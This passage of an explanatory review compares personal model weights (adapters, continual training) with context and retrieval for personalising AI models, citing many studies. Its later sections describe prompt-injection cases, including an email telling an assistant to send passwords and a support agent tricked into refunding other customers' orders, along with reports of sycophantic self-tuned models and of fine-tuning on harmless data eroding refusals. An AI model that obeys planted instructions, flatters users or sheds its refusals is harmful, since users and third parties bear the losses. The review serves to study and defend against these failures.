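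Adapters also helped when the history contained nothing similar to the request. When Tan and colleagues kept only each user's 100 least relevant items, retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6% on the citation task, below the unpersonalised model. An adapter trained on the same items stayed at 68.3%. Adapters have an advantage here because retrieval depends on finding useful items, while an adapter can learn a little from every item. But retrieval did slightly better than the adapter at rewriting tweets, even with irrelevant items.

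Retrieving more items narrowed the gap between retrieval alone and retrieval with an adapter. This suggests that adapters were partly making up for how little the model could read. The Profile-to-PEFT study is useful here because it also put the user's full history in the context. It used Qwen2.5-7B and up to 200 test users per task, and averaged the results over LaMP and a companion set of longer writing tasks:

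| Method | Classification accuracy | Word overlap in writing tasks | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 28.7 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 30.1 | 45 ms |
| Written profile | 56.5% | 31.2 | 67 ms |
| Full history in context | 57.5% | 31.0 | 462 ms |
| Adapter trained for each user | 56.8% | 30.1 | 36 ms |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 58.0% | 32.2 | 40 ms |

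The full history did slightly better than a trained adapter but took 13 times as long. A written profile came close to both and took less than twice as long as the adapter. For a service with these results, speed would be the main reason to use personal weights. The generated adapters did best, but by small margins, and the network that produced them had been trained on data from many other users.

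### Whether every user needs a private adapter

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues examined how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They trained a separate adapter for each user and looked for directions of change that the adapters shared. Out of 4,096 possible directions, 32 accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. Most of each adapter therefore seems to repeat what other users' adapters already contain.

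Their alternative, LINEUP, keeps a shared bank of 32 small adapter components. The user's history and the current request together select four of them, and the system adds a weighted mixture to the model:

$$\Delta_{u,x} = \sum_{k} w_k(u,x)\, F_k.$$

Here $F_k$ is a shared component, and its weight $w_k$ depends on both the user $u$ and the request $x$. Only a 16-byte code of eight numbers is trained for each user, and it makes a further small correction. The private adapters in the comparison had 4.19 million parameters each. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needed about 151 MB in total, nearly all of it shared, while private adapters needed 8.6 GB.

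LINEUP had the best average result on every measure in six LaMP tasks, again with Llama-2-7B. Four of them are:

| Method | Film tags (accuracy) | News categories (accuracy) | Ratings (average error) | Paper titles (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the task only | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 | 47.7 |
| Retrieval | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 | 50.4 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 | 53.5 |
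| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 | 56.4 |

Sui and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the eight-number code, accuracy on film tags was still 63.4%, so LINEUP could beat private adapters without training anything for the individual. When the selection was based only on the history and not on the request, accuracy fell to 58.5%. The help a user needs evidently varies a good deal between requests, but a fixed private adapter applies the same weight change to all of them.

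Although LINEUP works by changing weights, these results fit the argument for context quite well. The shared model learns a general skill in advance, and the user's history determines at runtime how the model applies it. The 16 bytes cover only the code, so the system also has to keep the history or a numerical summary of it. The study does not show that LINEUP would beat a current model that can process a long history, because it used a base model from 2023 and gave the retrieval baseline only a few items.

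The difference matters most for new users. With a single past item from the user, LINEUP classified news articles correctly 80.6% of the time and a private adapter 79.3%, compared with 78.3% for the model tuned on the task alone. These results and Salemi and Zamani's suggest that training separate weights from scratch is a poor choice for users with little data. These users do better with retrieval, or with a system that has already learned from other people how to use a short history.

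### Style and factual recall

Style should be the best case for personal weights, since it runs through everything a person writes and is hard to describe. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared personal adapters with retrieval on stories by 50 authors, measuring how much probability a model gave to each author's actual continuation of a story. With Qwen3-4B, a personal adapter raised the average log-probability per token by 0.473, which makes the actual next token about 60% more likely. Retrieving five passages by the same author raised it by only 0.060, which makes that token about 6% more likely. The adapter did better for every author.

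The advantage disappeared when Deng repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapter added only 0.003. Deng suggests this model's heavier instruction training was the reason. AI judges also disagreed about the Qwen results. One chose the adapter's text in 59.8% of comparisons, but a judge from another company chose it in only 45.9%.

LaMP's tweet task also tests style, because the model has to rewrite a message as its author would have written it. Retrieval did better than a private adapter in Salemi and Zamani's study and in the OPPU study. In the Profile-to-PEFT study, the trained adapters did worse than no personalisation, while the full history and the generated adapters both helped. Sui and colleagues found private adapters and retrieval almost level. Tweet histories are short, so the private adapters' weak results may again reflect a shortage of data. Overall, weights can capture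 style well when there is plenty of training text, but not reliably across models and tasks.

To test recall of facts, Deng generated conversation histories for 50 invented users and asked about things the users had or had not mentioned. One question was whether a user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy that was not in the history. When a fact had never come up, the retrieval system correctly said so 99.0% of the time. The adapter did so only 8.7% of the time and usually made up an answer. Adding an instruction to admit when something had not come up raised the adapter's score to 53.3%.

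The retrieval score is less impressive than it looks, because a system that denied everything would score 100% on these questions. When the fact was in the history, retrieval gave it only 35.3% of the time. The adapter did better, although the paper reports its score as 73.7% in one place and 56.3% in another. The retrieval system probably denied too much because it was instructed to say no when the retrieved text seemed irrelevant. Better searching could correct that. An adapter that invents an allergy is harder to correct, because there is no list of stored facts to check.

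### Consolidation against repeated summaries

Consolidation is meant to store facts in weights more reliably than ordinary training on a user's history does. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this overnight. A language model extracts facts from the day's conversations and writes about 20 short, differently worded practice exchanges about each fact. The system then trains an adapter on these exchanges and clears the context for the next day.

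They tested this in May 2026 on ten generated conversations about software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, using Qwen2.5-7B. The alternative was compaction, which coding assistants use when a conversation grows too long. A model replaced the conversation with a summary one-sixth as long, then work on the project continued for about 60,000 more tokens. After three such cycles, the researchers asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations:

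| What the model had | Working preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Repeated summaries | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter, no context | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Original conversation in context | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

This is strong evidence that an adapter can hold several hundred facts about a user's work. Extracting the facts and rephrasing them in varied ways seems to overcome much of the difficulty models have in using facts they were trained on. The adapter did slightly better than the full conversation on working preferences, such as wanting tests run before the assistant says a job is finished.

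It is much weaker evidence that weights beat context, because repeated summarising is a poor way to use context. If each summary shrinks everything equally, the first reduces a 60,000-token conversation to 10,000 tokens, the second leaves about 1,700 tokens of it, and the third about 280. A good summariser will favour important details, but it has to choose them before the questions are asked, and later summaries cannot recover what it drops. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred in the first cycle, with a fall from 90.1% to 43.2%.

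A service that kept the original text could search it instead. The consolidation system wrote out about 920 facts for each project before training. At 40 tokens per fact, the whole list would take about 37,000 tokens, well below the roughly 70,000 the model already read in the summary condition. The study did not test putting this list in the context or retrieving from it. Either would have been a fairer comparison. The model scored 90.1% with the original conversation, which suggests that it could use text well when it had the right text.

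Consolidation costs about $5 per user per night on rented hardware, or about $1,800 a year. This might be worthwhile for a professional programmer, but not for someone who mostly wants recipes.

### How stored memories age

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) provides the fairer comparison. It tested adapters, retrieval and long contexts on the same histories from eight simulated users, each with more than 100 conversation sessions. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B.

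Their adapters learn by self-distillation. The original model answers questions with notes about the user in its context, and acts as the teacher. The same model with an adapter, the student, has to answer without the notes. The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $q$, and training brings its probability for each token closer to the teacher's by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot \mid q)} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c, y_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<i})\Big),$$

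where $c$ is the notes and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. Because the student practises on its own answers, it learns to recover from the kinds of mistake it actually makes.

The questions below concerned the session that had just finished, or things that the user had never mentioned:

| Method | All questions | Facts that had changed | Facts never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations in context | 51.3% | 18.1% | 69.3% |
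| All extracted notes in context | 51.9% | 18.1% | 70.5% |
| Retrieval of five notes | 47.8% | 26.6% | 89.1% |
| Adapter with ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Adapter with self-distillation | 59.9% | 29.8% | 81.7% |
| Self-distilled adapter checked against notes | 66.1% | 35.1% | 99.4% |
| Perfect notes in context | 64.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% |

With self-distillation, the adapter beat retrieval for all eight users, which seriously challenges the view that facts about a user always belong in text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material did worse than every context-based method, so earlier failures of personal weights may have been due as much to the training method as to the use of weights.

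But the lead depends on the model and the test. The adapter beat a context containing all the extracted notes by 9.4 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 8.0 with 9 billion and only 1.2 with 27 billion. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, the two scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.4%. Larger models seem to make better use of the information in their context, and the main commercial assistants probably run on models much larger than these.

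The adapter also lost old facts as new training overwrote them. When Fang and colleagues asked the same questions again after further sessions, its accuracy fell steadily, from 59.9% to 32.4% after 80 sessions. Retrieval fell only from 47.8% to 40.1%, because a search finds an old note almost as easily as a new one. Retrieval became more accurate than the adapter after roughly 20 sessions, which might be three weeks for a daily user. Accuracy with raw conversations in the context collapsed by 40 sessions, once the relevant part no longer fitted, while accuracy with extracted notes held until about 60.

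Dennis and colleagues' adapters had stayed at 80% to 82% as new conversations accumulated because the team trained a fresh adapter each time on the facts from every conversation so far. This prevents forgetting, but the service has to keep all the facts as text, and training takes longer as the history grows. Four conversations took about 1.5 hours on an A100. If the time grew in proportion, a hundred would take about 37 hours, which is too long for a nightly update.

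Fang and colleagues' adapters need little computing to use once trained, because the model reads only the question. They estimate that the tokens saved make up for the extra tokens used to prepare an adapter after about 600 questions, compared with reading the full history every time. Compared with retrieval, this takes on the order of 100,000 questions. Neither figure includes the computing for the training itself. Few people will ask an assistant that many questions about themselves, and the researchers conclude that weights are better suited to knowledge that thousands of users need.

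The best system combines the adapter with retrieval from the notes. The adapter answers first, and the software searches the notes for evidence, using both the question and the proposed answer. If the notes support the answer, the system keeps it. Otherwise the original model writes a new one from the notes, without the adapter. This raised accuracy to 66.1%, and to 99.4% on facts that the user had never mentioned. Only 38% of the adapter's answers passed the check, so the original model wrote most of the final answers from the notes. Some of the improvement may come from searching twice, which the plain retrieval system did not do.

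Every method still scored poorly on facts that had changed. The adapter scored 29.8%, barely better than retrieval's 26.6%, and rehearsing old answers to prevent forgetting made it worse at updates because this retrained the model on the old values. Perfect notes supplied by the benchmark raised the score to 57.4%, so a large part of the difficulty was in writing good notes, which the adapters also needed for training. Text was at least easy to repair. When the software replaced outdated notes instead of keeping both versions, the share of the adapter's answers that conflicted with the notes fell from a third to about 1%.

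## The case for giving each person a model of their own

Advocates of personal weights could reply that most of these tests used small adapters and short user histories, and that a serious attempt would train on far more of a person's text and keep training as new text arrived. The essayist Gwern, who has founded a startup to pursue the idea, makes the fullest case for this approach.

Gwern calls such a model a guardian angel. It would train on Anna's emails, chats and notes until it could imitate her, predicting what she would say and choose. It would then do much of her work and screen her messages for scams. Gwern's great-aunt has her daughter screen her calls because she no longer trusts herself to spot a fraud. Gwern expects most people to need similar help as AI improves.

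Gwern complains that today's assistants have contexts too small to hold a record of a person's life, and fixed weights that do not change when users correct them. He also objects that the assistants all have much the same personality and follow instructions from strangers.

### What a search would miss

Context limits may matter more as people's records grow. Dan Biderman, a co-founder of the startup Engram, told Sequoia Capital that people would soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. Altman's ideal was a vastly larger context, while Gwern would put that material in the weights.

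Gwern also thinks a model can learn only a limited amount from reading its context. On this view, pretraining teaches the model to solve a large family of problems, and the context mainly helps it recognise which one it faces. Someone unlike anyone in the training data would therefore be hard to describe to the model, however many examples it read. Gwern's evidence is that a chatbot given 100,000 tokens of Gwern's writing still does not write like Gwern.

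However, Gwern also estimates that the main differences among people in personality and moral values amount to perhaps kilobits of information, given a suitable encoding. An 8 KB text profile can hold several kilobits, even allowing for the redundancy of ordinary English. If the estimate is right, the difficulty is finding the right few pages of information about a person, and more storage would not solve it.

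A more serious weakness of retrieval is that it depends on searching for the right thing. Suppose Ben asks whether to take a job in another city, and the most relevant item in his records is an email about his mother's knee operation. A search for jobs or cities would miss it. Jessy Lin, Engram's other founder in the interview, argued that such unprompted associations "can only happen in weights".

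That is too strong, because software can look for connections in advance and save them as notes. Training does not reliably produce these connections either, as Lampinen and colleagues showed by testing whether models could combine two statements. Gwern accepts that ordinary fine-tuning has this problem, and proposes having the model annotate and connect a person's documents before training on them. But the annotations are text, so a service could also retrieve them at runtime.

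The planned design depends on text in another way. It keeps everything in a log that software can add to but not alter, so that the owner can train a new model from it at any time. The log would then be the lasting record of the person, and the weights would be derived from it.

### Training while in use

If Anna spends an hour correcting a model with fixed weights, the corrections disappear with the conversation unless the software writes them down. Gwern proposes dynamic evaluation, which means training a model on new text as it arrives. While Anna types an email, the model predicts each token before she types it. Once the real token $w_t$ appears, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it more likely:

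$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta_t}(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

Here $w_{<t}$ is the text so far, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the token's log-probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. So a slightly different model predicts the next token. Researchers used this method in the 2010s to get the best predictions from recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model.

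Calculating an adjustment takes about twice as much computing as making a prediction, so Gwern estimates that the total is more than three times the computing of normal use. Processing many people's requests together is also harder when everyone's weights differ and keep changing. A personal model might offset some of the extra computing by being smaller or reading less context. Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month per person at first, and expects prices to fall quickly. But cheaper computing would also make shared models cheaper, so it would not by itself narrow the gap.

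Gwern argues that an agent given the right answer after each mistake need never repeat that mistake. One small update to the model's weights does not guarantee this. If Anna changes "8 ounces" to "225 g", the update makes grams a little more likely next time, and a much larger update could damage other abilities. A note such as "use grams" is available in full at the next request. Tablan and colleagues' banking agent improved by writing itself notes like this. Gwern objects that each note takes up context and may interfere with others. That worry is reasonable for someone who has made thousands of corrections, but weak for someone who has made only a few.

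Continual training can also overwrite old knowledge. Gwern considers this problem largely solved for big models if about 5% of the training text is older material. Fang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their adapters steadily lost old knowledge as training continued, though a larger model with all its weights trained might do better. Biderman, whose company depends on solving this problem, told Sequoia Capital that training on new data without destroying the model is "pretty hard".

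### Choosing what to ask

Gwern also wants the model to question its owner, because everyday records are repetitive and reveal little about how someone would act in an unusual situation. One approach is to keep several versions of the model and ask the questions on which they disagree. If version $m$ gives probabilities $p_m$ to the possible answers, a standard score for a question $q$ is

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(\cdot \mid q)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p_m(\cdot \mid q)\big),$$

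where $M$ is the number of versions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one version is 90% sure that Ben would say yes, and another is 90% sure that he would say no. The question scores 0.53 bits, because his answer will show which version understands him better. If both versions put the chance at 50%, the question scores zero, because his answer would not distinguish them.

Well-chosen questions can be a very efficient way to learn someone's preferences, since each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities. This is a good reason for assistants to ask more questions, but doing so does not require personal weights. A shared model could compare several written descriptions of a user, ask the question that best distinguishes between them, and save the answer as a note.

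### One personality for everyone

Gwern blames the sameness of chatbots on post-training, which rewards answers that most people like. Gwern judges that GPT-3 imitated Gwern better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro does now. If so, more intelligence and more data about a person do not solve the problem.

This is one writer's assessment, but the general complaint is plausible, given how ordinary reward models combine votes. It supports changing how developers train the shared model. GPT-3 was a shared model, and Gwern says that any base model (one that has only been pretrained) can imitate all sorts of people. Developers could preserve more of that range without training separate weights for each user.

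A faithful imitation might also serve its owner poorly. Gwern considers a guardian angel trustworthy "by definition" because it shares its owner's values. One commenter in a discussion of Gwern's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that some preferences refer to the person who holds them. If Ben wants to be promoted, his copy might learn to want either Ben's promotion or its own. An assistant that treats Ben as a separate person avoids this confusion. The commenter also noted that Gwern wants the copy to produce Ben's work "with higher quality", and that making a copy more capable without corrupting its values is most of the alignment problem.

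### Resisting planted instructions

An assistant that reads Anna's email may find a message telling it to send her passwords to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. Gwern argues that a shared model is vulnerable because it has to serve anyone, and almost any instruction would be legitimate for somebody. A model that had learned to act like Anna would treat the message as she would a phishing email, since she has no reason to send her passwords anywhere.

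Gwern introduces this claim with "I speculate", and it remains a conjecture. The closest evidence in its favour is *Open Character Training* (2025), which compared ways of giving a model one of 11 personas. Personas set by a system message were especially easy to break with prompts designed to make the model drop them, and the model often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Personas trained into the weights generally held up better. But the test measured whether the model stayed in character, and a model can stay in character while following a harmful instruction.

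Another approach, like Gwern's, makes the model less universal. Developers take a base model that has never learned to follow instructions and train it for one narrow task, such as summarising, in the hope that it will ignore any other request. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested this on three small models and found a trade-off between security and output quality. The problem would be harder for a guardian angel, because it has to do everything its owner might want.

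Shared models can also be trained to resist false instructions. *StruQ* (2024) describes a method that separates instructions from data in the input. Some training examples contain a false instruction in the data, paired with an answer that responds only to the real one. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) extends this training to more varied attacks and trains the model to reason about each instruction in its input. In one test, the trained model resisted 96.7% of simple attacks placed directly in the prompt, compared with 17.0% for an undefended model. For indirect attacks, the figures were 92.4% and 25.6%.

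These defences still fail sometimes. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), a customer service agent had to refund a damaged item. A model with an earlier trained defence followed planted instructions and refunded ten orders belonging to other customers, while the newer model refunded only the damaged item. Knowing the user might not have helped, because issuing refunds was a normal part of the job.

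None of these experiments tested a model trained on one person, so they neither confirm nor refute Gwern's conjecture. They do show that a shared model can become much more resistant without personal weights. A personal model would also have its own weaknesses. Another commenter on Gwern's essay suggested that attackers would disguise their attacks as new information about the owner's personality. If Anna buys flour from a mill, a message saying that the mill has changed its bank details would fit everything the model has learned about her. A model that trains on whatever it receives would also train on that message, unless software filtered it out.

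### Local knowledge and central power

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by Thinking Machines in July 2026, makes an economic and political case for letting people change a model's weights. The company sells tools for doing this. Its examples include a chef developing a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display. Both use knowledge that they could not fully write down, that differs between businesses, and that changes with each day's results. The company draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because this kind of knowledge cannot be collected in one place. Chess and mathematics, by contrast, have goals that are easy to state and rules that are the same everywhere.

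The argument gives a good reason for AI to use local information, but it favours weights less clearly than Thinking Machines suggests. Training also needs recorded examples, so if nobody has recorded how the chef judges a sauce, neither an adapter nor a note can capture it. If the chef's tastings and corrections are on record, a shared model could read some of them at runtime. Weights have the advantage when there are too many examples to read and no short description captures the pattern, as with Deng's authors, whose style one model learned far better from training than from retrieved passages.

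Thinking Machines' other argument is about values. A few laboratories now decide how the leading models behave, and each uses its previous model to help train and judge the next, so the same tastes can pass from one generation to another. Anyone who took over such a laboratory would control the values of an assistant that everybody used. The company instead proposes decentralised alignment, in which organisations and individuals train models on their own values, and these models compete, disagree and learn from one another.

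Thinking Machines says that these values "must be encoded in the model weights", because prompts change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. *Open Character Training* partly supports this. Thinking Machines also says that a model whose core behaviour changes with its prompt is open to repeated attack, but it cites Gwern's essay for this, so the two are not independent evidence.

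### Engram and River AI

Engram is trying to put similar ideas into practice. It launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey, according to Quartz (2026). Lin told Sequoia Capital that she imagines a world where "everyone has their own model". For now the company trains adapters for teams, which keep larger and better organised records than individuals do.

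Biderman argues by analogy with human memory. People take notes, but they also return to work the next day with a better sense of where to look. A trained model could have a similar intuition and avoid rereading the same files. He said this could cut the number of tokens a model processes by a factor of 100, and that some questions about people and priorities might take 100 tokens where the best models now need 100,000. He offered these figures as illustrations and gave no test results.

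Biderman expects some knowledge to stay outside the model, and the founders do not claim that weights should replace notes. He called the question of what to put inside the model "an unsolved problem". By analogy, he said people should write down last year's hotel room number but memorise the password to their home. This resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that weights suit knowledge that comes up often. Biderman acknowledged that facts which keep changing are hard to store in weights.

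Engram's technology is less like a separate model for everyone than the slogan suggests. Calcalist reports that it separates a reasoning layer from a memory layer, which can update within seconds or hours. It builds partly on a method called Cartridges, described in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. A model generates practice conversations about a set of documents. Training on these conversations produces a compact version of the saved states that the model would otherwise compute by reading the documents. Like an adapter, this compact version has to be trained, but the software loads it like context. General ability stays in a shared model and particular knowledge stays outside it, as the argument for context recommends, but nobody can read the knowledge in its stored form.

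River AI has similar ambitions for individuals, which its founder, Igor Babuschkin, explains in *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview published by General Catalyst, one of his investors. The company would like a user's request for a more casual tone to start "a learning process that updates the model's weights". Babuschkin says this is "not really possible today". River's current product lets developers fine-tune models, mostly with LoRA, but he says it takes too much data and coding to be useful to everyone. River plans to add personalisation next, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

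### Which goals need personal weights

These proposals combine three claims that can be true or false separately: that a model learns about a person better through its weights than through context, that people should control their own AI, and that many differently aligned models are safer than one.

By definition, only the claim about learning requires personal weights. The evidence for it is mixed, and is strongest for people with long histories and for patterns that are hard to describe.

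Controlling an AI could mean deciding what it stores about you, who can use that information, which model you use, or how the model behaves at a basic level. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, shows how context could give users control over the first two. In its design, the user controls a store of readable notes. When an app requests information, one component checks what the user has permitted, another selects the minimum needed for the task, and a log records the access. A restaurant app could learn about Anna's allergy without seeing her messages. The main obstacles are keeping the notes current without constant effort from the user, and persuading companies to build such a store when those best placed to do so also benefit most from keeping users' information to themselves.

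Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models*, recommends that people who want control over the model itself run one with downloadable weights on their own computer. A company then cannot withdraw a version they rely on. But this control does not require personalised weights, because a person can also run an unmodified shared model locally with a file of notes. An adapter on a company's servers gives its user little control, because the company can still retire the model the adapter depends on.

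Raffel also has an economic reason for wanting user-specific models. If employers could access a person's model only by working with that person, the model would make the person more valuable instead of replacing them. A private collection of notes and examples might have the same effect. Either way, the benefit depends on the worker owning the material, and an employer could claim an adapter trained on company work as easily as a folder of documents.

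Some kinds of control over a model's behaviour require changing its weights. If training makes a model refuse a request or favour certain values, instructions may not be enough to change this. But people could choose between several differently trained models, or share one with a community, instead of each having their own.

The claim about safety needs different models, but they do not have to be personal. Suppose that $N$ personal models are built on one shared base. The base has a probability $q$ of a serious flaw that they all inherit, and each model has an independent probability $p$ of developing one of its own. The probability that all of them are flawed is

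$$q + (1-q)\,p^N.$$

If $q$ is 5%, this never falls below 5%, even with a billion adapters. A few models with independently trained bases could do better.

Variety can also increase risk. If a single dangerous model could cause a disaster, the risk depends on the chance that at least one model is dangerous. If the shared base model has no flaw and each of $N$ personal models independently has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, that chance is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a million models and a one-in-a-million chance for each, it is 63%. Decentralised alignment therefore protects better against a captured laboratory or a mistake that every assistant shares than against a danger that one bad model could create alone.

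### Changing values, disagreement and harmful aims

Suppose Ben wrote as a religious believer for ten years and has had doubts for the past three months. About 2.5% of his records date from the months of doubt, so a model trained to predict him would mostly learn from what he wrote as a believer. Gwern's answer is that the model can ask him. But as a commenter on Gwern's essay pointed out, someone leaving a faith or a marriage may want help staying at one time and help leaving at another. The same commenter asked whether a model should help a betting addict find better odds or help her stop.

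Runtime context can represent the conflict between a gambling addict's urge to bet and her wish to stop more clearly than training can, though it does not settle which should count. Training a model on her behaviour gives the most influence to what she does most often, which is bet. Her decision to stop might be a single sentence in her records. If that sentence is kept as a note in the model's context, it can take priority over a thousand bets, and she can check whether it is still there.

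A digital twin poses a different problem for a user who wants to be challenged, because a model that predicts her well will reproduce her blind spots. One commenter on Gwern's essay had fine-tuned models to match their own behaviour and found them extremely sycophantic, agreeing with the commenter at the expense of good judgement. Another had described in writing where they wanted opposition, and said that this reduced sycophancy a lot. These are anecdotes, but they make sense, because wanting criticism is a preference about how an assistant should behave and may show up little in a person's own writing. Gwern also wants the model to help its owner develop and to ask probing questions. Training could reward this, but it would then aim to help the person rather than imitate them.

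A model that ignores strangers because it serves only its owner would also ignore the interests of the people its owner cheats. In a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's proposal, a commenter asked what would happen if someone trained a model to replicate a successful scammer. Gwern offers no safeguard in the essay, writing that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem", where the principal is the owner and GA stands for guardian angel.

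The danger depends on who controls the weights. A company that hosts a scammer's adapter can still screen requests and refuse to help, but a scammer who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Thinking Machines concedes that anyone able to shape a model can also shape it for ill, and promises research on making models safer without taking ownership from users. Raffel, who supports downloadable models, doubts that anyone can make them fully robust to such training, and hopes instead to make the training too expensive to be worthwhile.

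## Safety risks of changing weights for each user

A well-meaning service can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless text, even though it isn't trying to remove the model's refusals as a scammer might.

### What a safety test covers

Before releasing a model, a developer sends it many requests and checks the answers. This gives an estimate of how often the model misbehaves:

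$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[h(x,y)\big],$$

where $h(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer $y$ to the request $x$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over the requests and contexts in the test. If the service then gives Anna an adapter, her risk is $R(\theta + \Delta_{\text{Anna}})$. This could be lower than $R(\theta)$ or much higher, and the developer's test can't settle which, because nobody sent the test requests to Anna's version.

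The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that no firewall separates "safety weights" from the rest, so later learning can overwrite what made a model safe. An adapter leaves the original weights intact, but the model computes with the sum of the two, so the adapter can still cancel part of what safety training added. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, describes this as losing the "last-mover advantage". Developers normally do safety training last, but a personal adapter comes after it.

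One objection is that a user's notes in the context change the model's behaviour just as an adapter would, and nobody can test every possible note. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different 20-token notes. Most are gibberish, but testing can still cover only a tiny share of the sensible ones.

A defender of context can reply that text is easier to investigate. If Anna gets a dangerous answer and the service has logged what the model read, the service can rerun the request with the same weights, removing her notes one at a time until the answer changes. It can then delete only the note responsible. With an adapter, the service can switch it off to see whether the problem disappears, but can't remove one line as it can with text. Finding the training example responsible could mean retraining the adapter many times.

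The reply works well for diagnosis and repair, but it does much less to show that context is safe, because the investigation starts only after something has gone wrong. Two notes may cause a problem only in combination, and the log itself stores private text. A stored history has other dangers, including sycophancy and planted memories.

Still, developers can train the shared model in advance to resist bad contexts, as they do with prompt injection. An adapter changes that trained model, so it may weaken the resistance. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made a similar point in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Safeguards that a company designed for people who could only send prompts may not hold when customers can fine-tune the model.

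A service can estimate how many adapters are unsafe by testing a random sample. If it tests 3,000 and finds no unsafe ones, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are unsafe. With a million users, that could still leave almost a thousand unsafe adapters, and the service would not know whose they were. Sampling notes has the same limit, but if the shared model handles some kind of note badly, retraining it once fixes the problem for every user. If the service uses adapters, replacing the shared model also means training a million new adapters.

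### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small number of harmful examples removed most of the models' safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened the safeguards, but less.

The effect persists in newer models. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained LoRA adapters for four models on harmless data, going through each dataset once. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points:

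| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Code | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 | – | – |
| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. The same code data lowered refusals by 64.5 points in one model and by 0.3 in another, so a service can't predict the damage from the training data alone.

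One likely reason is that nothing in ordinary fine-tuning protects refusals. Anna's adapter is trained to make her past text more probable. Her emails contain no requests for help with crimes, so a change that predicts them slightly better counts as an improvement even if it also disrupts refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that refusals depend on an internal routing mechanism, which training on harmless text disrupts without destroying the model's ability to refuse. That would explain why developers can often restore refusals.

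Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, for five passes each, and asked 1,840 safety questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then rarer. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and a 4-billion-parameter model that began with 27% harmful answers usually became safer.

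The two studies measured different things. Seth and colleagues counted refusals, but a model can also respond safely by explaining why a request is dangerous. They also stopped training after one pass through the data, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models tended to be at their worst. A service training millions of adapters would also have a reason to stop early.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to measure. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Another model was safer than the original on one benchmark but less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even trivial changes to the training set-up could shift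 safety scores considerably.

General safety benchmarks can also miss failures in a specific domain. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. But on questions designed to draw out unlawful lending advice, the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from an already high 66.7% to 95.8%.

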